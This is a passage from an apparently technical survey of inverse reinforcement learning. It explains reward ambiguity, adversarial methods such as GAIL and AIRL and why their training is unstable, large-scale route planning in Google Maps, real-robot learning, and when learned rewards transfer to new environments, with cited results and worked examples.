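|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards, even though "cake slightly ahead" is nearly right. Non-compatibility distinguishes that reward from "only soup is good", but gives the same low score to the last reward, which is badly wrong about both cake and soup, because someone who always eats muffins reveals nothing about how cake and soup compare. Non-compatibility makes the ambiguity easier to compute with but does not reduce it.

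The algorithm, CATY-IRL (short for "compatibility for IRL"), first explores the environment, without using the demonstrations, until it can estimate the best possible total for any reward of interest. Then, for each candidate reward, it estimates the expert's total from the demonstrations, subtracts this from the best possible total, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. If the estimated difference is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true difference is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold.

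The following table shows how much data is sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors, when any reward of the given form is a candidate. $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

| Environment | Expert recordings | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, any reward | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Finite, reward linear in $d$ features | $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
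| Linear Markov decision process | $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

The last row does not depend on the number of states, so the method can in principle handle continuous states. For finite environments with arbitrary rewards, Lazzati and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer exploration runs than CATY-IRL. They have no matching lower bound for the linear case. There, the exploration required grows polynomially with the length of the task, but doubling the length still multiplies it by 32.

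These guarantees don't mean that IRL is efficient in general. CATY-IRL evaluates rewards that someone proposes but doesn't search for a good one. Lazzati and colleagues say the linear model's assumptions are too strong for most real applications, and they did not test the algorithm in experiments.

### Two hundred million road segments

The best evidence that IRL can be computationally feasible at a large scale comes from route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes learning a reward for a road network of 200 million states from 110 million recorded trips. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published real-world application of IRL they knew of. Training the global model took 1.4 GPU-years on Nvidia V100 chips, equivalent to about five days on 100 of them.

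The baseline was a fixed reward that combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of trips on which the system's best route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was 24.1 percent.

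Much of the speed comes from special features of road maps. The researchers know the dynamics, a turn always leads to the same road, and each junction offers only a few turns. For any reward, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the best route quickly. Most trips are also local, so the researchers could split the world into regions and train a separate reward for each in parallel. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* explains that the regions can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end.

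Barnes and colleagues also reduced the computation in the inner loop. Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), applies the slow maximum entropy calculation only to the next $H$ road segments and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. With $H = 10$, it trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many nearby options and only roughly estimating the rest. Merging road segments that offer no choice, and splitting the few junctions with many exits, made training another 2.7 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

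RHIP is also more stable than the maximum entropy method. On a map with loops, the maximum entropy method sums over infinitely many routes, because a route can go round a block any number of times. If the penalties for driving get too close to zero, this sum stops converging, and Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training error, which they could control by choosing the starting weights and learning rates carefully. RHIP with a finite $H$ provably avoids the problem.

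Learning a reward instead of a policy also greatly reduced the number of values needed at this scale. The destination changes with every trip, so a table of policies would need an entry for each combination of location, destination and turn. With 200 million states, there are $4 \times 10^{16}$ pairs of location and destination. The reward needs only one number per road segment and turn, whatever the destination. Google can compute these numbers once, store them and answer each request with an ordinary route search.

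The choice of IRL algorithm contributed little to the gain in accuracy. In the nine metropolitan areas, the hand-tuned reward matched 42.7 percent of driving trips, and RHIP with a simple linear reward matched 45.5 percent. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustable number for every road segment to the linear reward, 360 million parameters in all, raised RHIP's match rate to 50.3 percent. Maximum entropy IRL with the same large reward matched 50.1 percent.

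Some of those 360 million numbers compensate for errors in the map instead of describing what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although nobody closes the gate. The hand-tuned reward sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned reward gave the gated segment a large bonus, which cancelled the error. The bonus improves routes but is useful only on that road, and it would become a mistake once somebody corrected the map.

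## Adversarial training and why it is unstable

Adversarial methods alternate between small updates to the reward and small updates to the policy, instead of solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after each change to the reward. The reward comes from a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the learner. The learner gets a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's, so as it improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs.

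### GAIL: imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. Its discriminator $D(s,a)$ outputs the estimated probability that a step with state $s$ and action $a$ came from the expert. Kang gives the objective as

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

where the first average is over the expert's steps and the second over the learner's. One training cycle goes as follows:

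1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the expert's steps and falls on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's steps the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. Make a small improvement to the policy under these rewards, and return to step 1.

Suppose a particular state and action make up a fraction $p$ of the expert's steps and a fraction $q$ of the learner's. They contribute $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$ to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, so the best possible output is

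$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

In the A–B–G example, the noisy expert goes right at B 65 percent of the time. Suppose the learner visits B as often as the expert but goes right only half the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.57 for going right and 0.41 for staying, which gives rewards of 0.83 and 0.53, so the next policy update makes going right more common. If that update overshoots to 80 percent, the rewards become 0.59 for going right and 1.01 for staying, and the following update makes going right less common.

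Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. When the divergence is zero, $p = q$ for every step, so the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and every action receives a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Since this final reward is the same for good and bad actions, a new policy trained on it from scratch would learn nothing, so GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward.

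### AIRL: building the policy into the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward could survive training. In their method, AIRL, it has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The program already knows the learner's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the discriminator only has to learn the score $f$. A cycle again starts by running the policy and training the discriminator to separate the two sets of steps. The learner's reward is then

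$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

and any standard algorithm can use it to update the policy. Averaged over the learner's actions, the second term is the policy's entropy. The learner therefore maximises the total of $f$ plus a bonus for unpredictable choices, like the noisy expert in the maximum entropy model.

At B, when the learner goes right half the time, the discriminator's best outputs are still 0.57 for going right and 0.41 for staying. To produce them, $e^f$ must now equal the expert's probabilities, 0.65 and 0.35. The rewards are 0.26 and −0.36. If the learner overshoots and goes right 80 percent of the time, the rewards change to −0.21 and 0.56, but $f$ stays the same. $f$ stays fixed only while the expert and the learner visit B equally often. In general, it also includes the logarithm of the ratio between their visits to the state, so it keeps changing until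 those match.

When the learner has matched the expert, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. This requires $e^f = \pi$, and $\pi$ now equals $\pi_E$, so

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

This is the same trivial reward that cloning the expert would give. It combines the immediate reward of an action with the value of what follows.

### When AIRL's score contains a genuine reward

To separate the two parts, Fu and colleagues give the score the structure of a shaped reward:

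$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ the value function. Kang lists four conditions under which this works:

1. The true reward and the learned $g$ both depend only on the state.
2. The dynamics are deterministic.
3. The states are sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must join all the states.
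4. Training reaches the exact point where the learner matches the expert and the discriminator is the best possible one.

With a noise level of 1, the first two conditions imply that $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $r$ is the true reward. The fourth condition makes this equal to $f$. Writing $\Delta$ for the error $h - V$ and rearranging gives

$$g(s) - r(s) - \Delta(s) = -\gamma\Delta(s').$$

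The left side depends only on the current state, so $\Delta$ must be the same at every state that $s$ can lead to. The third condition extends this to all states, so $\Delta$ is a constant $c$. Then $g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)c$, so AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant.

Dropping any of the conditions can bring the ambiguity back. The reward in the A–B–G example belongs to an action, which breaks the first condition, and a $g$ that depends only on the state would imply that the expert dislikes every step. If $g$ can also depend on the action, any amount of shaping can move between $g$ and $h$. When outcomes are random, $f$ varies with the next state but $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ does not, so an exact match may be impossible. Kang notes that a later variant replaces $h(s')$ with its predicted average, which fixes the mismatch but doesn't by itself make the reward unique.

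Connections matter, for example, when a robot on a chessboard must move one square horizontally or vertically at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 0.9 from that of every black one is a form of shaping, so the change can't be detected from the robot's behaviour. Allowing the robot to stay put removes the problem.

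The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in practice. If training stops early or the discriminator is imperfect, $f$ partly reflects the current state of the adversarial training between the two networks. Fu and colleagues did recover the true reward with a state-only $g$ in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, but when $g$ could also depend on the action, they recovered a shaped reward.

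### Why training goes wrong

In adversarial training, the reward changes with each update of the discriminator, so the policy lacks the fixed goal that would let it improve steadily, and the learner's estimates of future reward are partly out of date. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, measured the effect in MPAIL2, a robot learning system with both a policy and a planner. The planner compares possible futures under the latest reward before each action, while the policy reflects past training. In a simulated block-pushing task, the planner succeeded 48 percent of the time and the policy alone 22 percent after 100 training iterations, when the learned reward was still changing quickly. After 500 iterations, when the reward had settled, the policy succeeded 63 percent of the time and the planner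 34 percent.

A discriminator trained only on the learner's latest behaviour can also lose its ability to reject earlier behaviour. According to Fu and colleagues, this makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch, because it is fitted only to the mistakes the learner was making at the end. They partly fixed this by keeping examples from the previous 20 iterations in the discriminator's training data.

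The discriminator's strength matters too. If it perfectly separates the expert's steps from the learner's, its output and GAIL's reward are both close to zero for every learner step, whether the step was nearly right or hopeless. If it is too weak, its output stays near one half, which also gives the learner no guidance. Fu and colleagues tested a discriminator that judged whole recordings instead of single steps, and it easily overfitted the 50 demonstrations. The learner trained with it scored 461 on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 1,359 for GAIL, 1,239 for AIRL and 1,538 for the expert.

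Han and colleagues observed the opposite failure when they let the reward influence how MPAIL2 encodes camera images. In four of five runs, the encodings of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training. The reward could then no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's behaviour, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

Designers usually restrain the discriminator with a regulariser, and the choice has a large effect. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) trained GAIL on three small Atari-style games, scoring random play as 0 and the expert as 1. GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regulariser, 0.73 with a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output, and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network can respond to its input.

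Even a discriminator of the right strength may pick up the wrong difference, because it is trained to tell the expert from the learner and can use any consistent difference to do so. If the operator recorded all the demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the discriminator can tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts by image brightness alone. A successful grasp then earns as little reward as a failed one. The same can happen with differences in style, for example if the expert moves smoothly and the learner jerkily.

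Han and colleagues suspect a related problem in block pushing. Their demonstrations never show the block slipping away, so the learned reward may penalise a learner that loses the block and recovers it. Such errors are hard to detect from the reward's values. On the real robot, the learned reward was higher when the block ended closer to the goal, but untrained reward networks gave correlations of similar strength, with a random sign, because almost any function of the image varies with the block's position.

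### The formula that turns a classifier into a reward

Adversarial methods also differ in how they convert the discriminator's output into a reward. If $\ell = \log(p/q)$ is the discriminator's estimate of how much more often the expert takes a step than the learner does, then the main formulas give these rewards:

| Method | Reward | $\ell=-2$ | $\ell=-1$ | $\ell=0$ | $\ell=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
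| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,(\tanh \ell + 1)$ | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Chirra and colleagues found that most of the learner's steps have an $\ell$ between −1 and 0. AIRL's rewards are therefore mostly negative, which gives the learner an incentive to end the run early in any task that allows it. At −0.5 per step, a run of 1,000 steps totals −500, while falling over after ten steps totals only −5. GAIL's rewards are always positive, so they don't create this incentive, but a nearly random step gets almost a fifth of the reward of one that matches the expert.

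Chirra and colleagues found DAIL through an automated search in which a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined existing formulas into new ones. For each candidate, they trained a policy on a simplified version of Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. The search evaluated 200 candidates in three hours. On that game, DAIL reduced the distance by 20 percent compared with GAIL and raised the normalised score by 12.5 percent. It gives almost no reward for nearly random steps and never gives a reward above 1, and both features may help keep training stable.

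The formula also outperformed the others on two games that were not used in the search. On simulated robots it had the best average score, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. DAIL's results still depended on the discriminator's regulariser. Its average on the three games ranged from 0.61 to 0.96, and it beat GAIL under three of the five options. No theory guarantees that training with the formula converges.

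### Doing without the discriminator

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) uses constant labels instead of a trained discriminator. Every recorded expert step gets a reward of 1, every step the learner takes gets 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on an equal mix of both. A step that makes up a fraction $p$ of the expert's data and $q$ of the learner's has an average label of $p/(p+q)$, which is the output of GAIL's best discriminator. SQIL thus provides the same signal without a second network that could overfit or lag behind. The signal also fades in the same way, since a learner that copies the expert perfectly gets 0 for the same steps that earn 1 in the recordings. SQIL does not produce a reward that can be reused elsewhere.

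IQ-Learn, from 2021, learns a single function $Q(s,a)$ and derives everything else from it. The policy is the noisy expert's policy for those action values, and the reward is whatever makes them consistent:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')].$$

Kang shows that the main part of IQ-Learn's objective equals the average log-probability of the expert's actions, the quantity that behavioural cloning maximises. The rest is a penalty on large rewards. Shaping has no effect on the main part, so the penalty alone determines which of the equivalent rewards IQ-Learn returns. In the A–B–G example, the average squared reward along the expert's path is about 0.3 under the original reward and 0.012 under the version that gives a reward of −1/9 for every step. A squared penalty is therefore smaller for the second version, in which the expert gets nothing for reaching the goal. IQ-Learn gains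 stability, but there is no basis for treating the reward it learns as the expert's.

Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) keeps an explicit reward and alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. That step raises the reward of the expert's behaviour and lowers the reward of the learner's, much as in an adversarial method. Unlike an adversarial method, ML-IRL changes the reward only slightly each time, in steps that shrink as training goes on. It provably converges if it computes each policy exactly, but an individual step can still make the fit worse. An offline version doesn't interact with the environment, but it has to estimate the dynamics from recordings.

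### A guarantee of steady improvement

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to ensure that no step makes the fit worse. Let $\ell(\theta)$ now be the average log-probability of the expert's actions when the reward has parameters $\theta$. Up to a constant, it equals the expert's return minus the return of the best policy for that reward, counting the entropy bonus. Computing it for a new reward would mean training a new policy. The researchers therefore use an approximation, $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, which keeps the old policy, and prove that

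$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, and $C$ is a constant. Trust region reward optimization (TRRO) chooses the new reward that maximises the right-hand side. Keeping the old reward gives exactly the old fit, so the maximum can't be worse than that fit. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and exact policy optimisation.

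The guarantee is weak because $C$ is enormous. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, $C$ is about 3.6 billion. Changing the reward by at most $\epsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by no more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $200\epsilon$, while the penalty is 3.6 billion times $\epsilon$. The right-hand side is therefore highest when the reward doesn't change, so the fit avoids getting worse only by staying the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large and that a method of this type can get stuck at its current reward.

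The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimization (PIRO), replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient, which rises when the reward changes more than a target amount and falls when it changes less. It also measures the reward change on sampled steps and trains the policy only approximately. The guarantee does not apply to PIRO, so the evidence for it is experimental. The table gives average scores over five runs on simulated robots, with a single demonstration per task.

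| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

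PIRO nearly matches or exceeds the expert on all five tasks, and its learning curves are smoother than those of most other methods. ML-IRL already achieves much of the gain. PIRO's lead is larger on harder tasks. In the smallest of three mazes, it scored 25.7, compared with 11.9 for the next best method and 35.6 for the expert. Each iteration takes 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, though Chen and colleagues report that PIRO's faster convergence makes up for this.

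AIRL does far worse than GAIL on Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the run, but better on HalfCheetah, where it doesn't. This is consistent with negative rewards leading the learner to fall early, although Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation. The adversarial results may also depend on the set-up. FILTER, the restart method, did well with 25 demonstrations in Swamy and colleagues' experiments but scored −376 on Ant in those of Chen and colleagues, who gave all methods the same batch sizes and number of training steps. That is fair in one sense but may hurt methods that need careful tuning.

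### Learning on real robots

Simulated robots can practise for millions of steps, but on a real robot someone has to reset the objects after every attempt. Han and colleagues trained MPAIL2 on two real robot arms, with no simulator, pretraining or designed reward. The learner received the camera images and joint readings from 10 to 15 demonstrations, but not the actions. Its reward is a score that training raises on demonstrations and lowers on the robot's own experience, with a penalty on steep changes in the score. Keeping all past experience, rather than only the latest, makes the score more stable. The system also learns a *world model*, which predicts the effects of actions so that the planner can compare possible outcomes before the robot acts.

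Han and colleagues compared MPAIL2 with cloning and with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), both of which also received the demonstrated actions. In block pushing, RLPD had a designed reward that increased as the gripper approached the block and as the block approached the line. In the other two tasks, a person labelled RLPD's progress during training. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs. "Best" is the most successful saved version of the system, and "last" is the final one.

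| Task | Demonstrations | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | No planner, best | Cloning | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 10 | 100 | 62 | 64 | 94 | 0 |
| Pick up a block and place it | 10 | 82 | 68 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 15 | 55 | 35 | 4 | 34 | 0 |

MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place the block in under 40 minutes, including resets. After a failed grasp it often went back and tried again, while the cloned policy usually carried on with an empty gripper. But training is still unstable, as the gap between the best and last versions shows. Han and colleagues picked the best version afterward, using success labels that a robot learning on its own would not have. In block pushing, the final version did much worse than cloning.

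RLPD's zero scores don't show that a learned reward is better than a designed one. Han and colleagues present the result as a comparison of how efficiently the methods learn from a small amount of practice, and earlier successes with RLPD on real robots almost always used pretrained vision. However, they also ran RLPD for 300 episodes of block pushing, twice the normal budget, and it did not improve.

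A fairer test of the reward compares RLPD with an adversarial learner that has almost the same architecture and no planner or world model. This learner also scored zero on every real task, though it learned to reach for the objects. In simulated block pushing, the learned reward helped when the input was images. The adversarial learner reached 59 percent by the end of training, while RLPD, which uses a designed reward, stayed at zero. The designed reward helped when both received exact positions instead, with RLPD reaching 60 percent and the adversarial learner 25. On the real robots, a learned reward succeeded only in systems that also had a world model. Han and colleagues did not test MPAIL2's world model and planner with a designed reward, so it is unclear how much of MPAIL2's success comes from the learned reward.

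## Whether a learned reward works in a new environment

The main promise of IRL is *reward transfer*, which means using a reward inferred in one environment to train a policy in another. Transfer is harder than imitation because some ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in the original environment can lead to bad behaviour in the new one.

### How shaping becomes harmful

Potential shaping adds $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward of each action, where $P$ stands for the dynamics. If the learned reward is a table with one number for each state and action, the second term, the repayment, stays the same when the dynamics change to $P'$, although the correct repayment is now $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\Phi(s')]$. The old table therefore equals a correctly shaped reward for the new environment plus a residue:

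$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_P[\Phi(s')]\big).$$

The residue can differ between actions in the same state, so it can change which action is best.

Suppose that in the A–B–G example, going right from A now fails half the time and leaves the agent at A. Under the true reward, an agent that keeps trying gets

$$V(A) = 0.9\,(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,V(A)), \quad \text{so} \quad V(A) = 0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82.$$

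Standing still for ever is worth 0, so trying is best. Now take the shaped reward with a potential of 5 at B. It charges 4.5 for every attempt to leave A, although the correct charge has fallen to 2.25, so the residue is −2.25. The value of always trying becomes

$$V(A) = -4.5 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 6 + 0.5\,V(A)), \quad \text{so} \quad V(A) = -1.8/0.55 \approx -3.27.$$

Standing still is still worth 0, so an agent trained on this reward never leaves A.

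If the reward also depended on the next state and subtracted the 4.5 only when the agent reached B, the value of trying would be 0.82 again and the problem would disappear. But no attempt failed in the original environment, so the demonstrations contain no information about what the reward for a failed attempt should be.

The reward of −1/9 per step still works in the slippery environment because its potential is the same at A and B. It fails if the environment instead has a trapdoor at A that takes an agent that stands still straight to G. An agent that is only penalized for taking steps will use the trapdoor and miss the reward for going right at B.

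| Environment | Best action at A, true reward | Potential of 5 at B | −1/9 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Right |
| Right from A fails half the time | Right | Stay | Right |
| Trapdoor at A | Right | Right | Stay |

### What experts in other environments reveal

The same effect can help identify the reward. If we see an expert in the slippery environment keep trying to leave A, we can rule out the reward with a potential of 5 at B. More generally, a potential remains possible here only if its residue is zero. In the slippery environment, the residue for going right at A is $0.45\,(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))$, so the two potentials must be equal. With the trapdoor, the residue for standing still is $-0.9\,\Phi(A)$, because the potential at G is zero. Observing noisy experts in all three environments would therefore show that the potential is zero everywhere, which identifies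 the true reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a test that a computer can run. Two experts have the same reward but act under different dynamics, different discount factors, or both. For each expert, every state has one unknown value, which makes $2|S|$ unknowns for $|S|$ states. The two experts' policies must imply the same reward for every state and action, which gives a system of linear equations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

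$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1,$$

where $P^i_a$ is expert $i$'s table of transition probabilities for action $a$. The missing 1 is the constant, which no behaviour can reveal. The original and slippery environments fail the test, with a rank of 4 instead of 5, because the penalty of 1/9 per step fits both.

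The condition held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments that Rolland and colleagues tried. It also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in the probability setting for moves going astray, which was 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. But it always fails when part of the state changes independently of the agent. For example, a driver can't affect the weather, so a bonus for sunny days doesn't change how anyone drives, and no number of experts can reveal whether the bonus exists.

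Such a bonus is also harmless in a new environment where the driver still can't affect the weather, so a reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to two experts is guaranteed to work in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. In a grid with changing wind, four experts were enough for transfer to any distribution of wind directions, although they didn't fully identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two experts were enough for transfer to an economy with much larger productivity shocks.

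### When the demonstrations are limited

These results assume that the researcher knows each expert's exact policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank test can be badly misleading without that knowledge. In its example, the expert wants to be in the second of two states. In the first environment, actions don't affect which state the expert reaches, so the expert chooses at random. In the second environment, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The pair of environments passes the rank test however small this effect is. Yet the reward with its sign reversed fits the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, so a realistic number of demonstrations may not exclude it. An agent trained on this reversed reward in a third environment,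 where actions matter, would pursue the state that the expert wants to avoid.

They therefore measure *how* different two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal. Geometrically, these sets are flat subspaces, like planes through the origin, and they always share the direction that adds a constant to every reward. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between them once that direction is set aside. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics falls short of the best policy by at most

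$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and on how noisy the expert is. Reducing the angle from 90 degrees to 10 makes the bound about 66 times as large.

The constants make the guarantee very weak in practice. For the usual noisy expert with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a noise level of 1, just two of the factors in the bound multiply $\hat\varepsilon$ by about $8 \times 10^{15}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the bound describes the worst case. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original.

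Their experiment supports the claim that the angle affects transfer. Two experts crossed a grid, with winds at right angles to each other. The researchers then used the learned reward to train new policies on a grid with wind from a third direction and on a windless grid with the movement commands switched around. The reward transferred better when the experts' winds were stronger, which made their two environments differ more.

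### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If reconfiguring an environment is cheap and an expert's time is expensive, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. A robotics lab can easily change the weight of an object, for example, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm for choosing from a fixed list of environments:

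1. Collect demonstrations from each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. For each environment, estimate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the strongest response, update the reward and return to step 2.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily optimal with a known noise level. After the first phase, its worst shortfall across the listed environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of listed environments affects only the first phase. In an environment outside the list, parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal can cause additional error, which more demonstrations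 from the listed environments won't reduce.

The researchers tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, then tested it under 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" lists, all pairs of environments differed by about the same amount, while the "mixed" lists included both similar and very different pairs.

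| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments carefully helps most with the mixed lists, where some environments add little information. The version without the first phase does slightly better, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. IRL in a single environment does worse than cloning in both columns, so inferring a reward helps here only when the demonstrations come from several environments.

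In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. When walls block every goal, a noisy expert wanders at random, which reveals that all reachable cells have the same reward. All these environments were small enough for exact calculation, and the researchers leave larger problems to future work.

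### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Transfer normally means first inferring the reward from the expert's environment (the source), then using it to find a policy for the new environment (the target). Any error in the inferred reward carries over into the second step. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve the equations for both environments together. They use a *minimax* method, which chooses value functions to minimize the largest violation of the equations, as measured by a set of test functions.

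The joint method adds a correction to the target's equations that cancels the direct effect of a small fitting error in the source. A fitting error of 0.1 shifts the two-step method's target values by an amount proportional to 0.1, but shifts the joint method's by an amount roughly proportional to its square, 0.01. The correction doesn't remove errors caused by estimating either environment's dynamics from limited data.

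The method needs recorded transitions from the target environment, but not rewards or expert behaviour. It also needs an anchor action or a similar assumption to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The main analysis assumes that the expert's policy is known, that the data cover the relevant states and actions, and that the candidate functions include the correct ones. Under these assumptions, the upper bound on both methods' regret falls with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from each environment.

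Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatments. The target environment differed from the source in its patient dynamics, discount factor and noise level. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method predicted how well patients would do under its policy much more accurately, reducing the mean squared error in the value of each state from 83.38 to 6.739. But it barely improved the choice of treatment, with the policy's regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

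### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Sometimes demonstrations are available from only one environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the *centroid*, their term for the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that does best on average over many rewards is also the best policy for their average.

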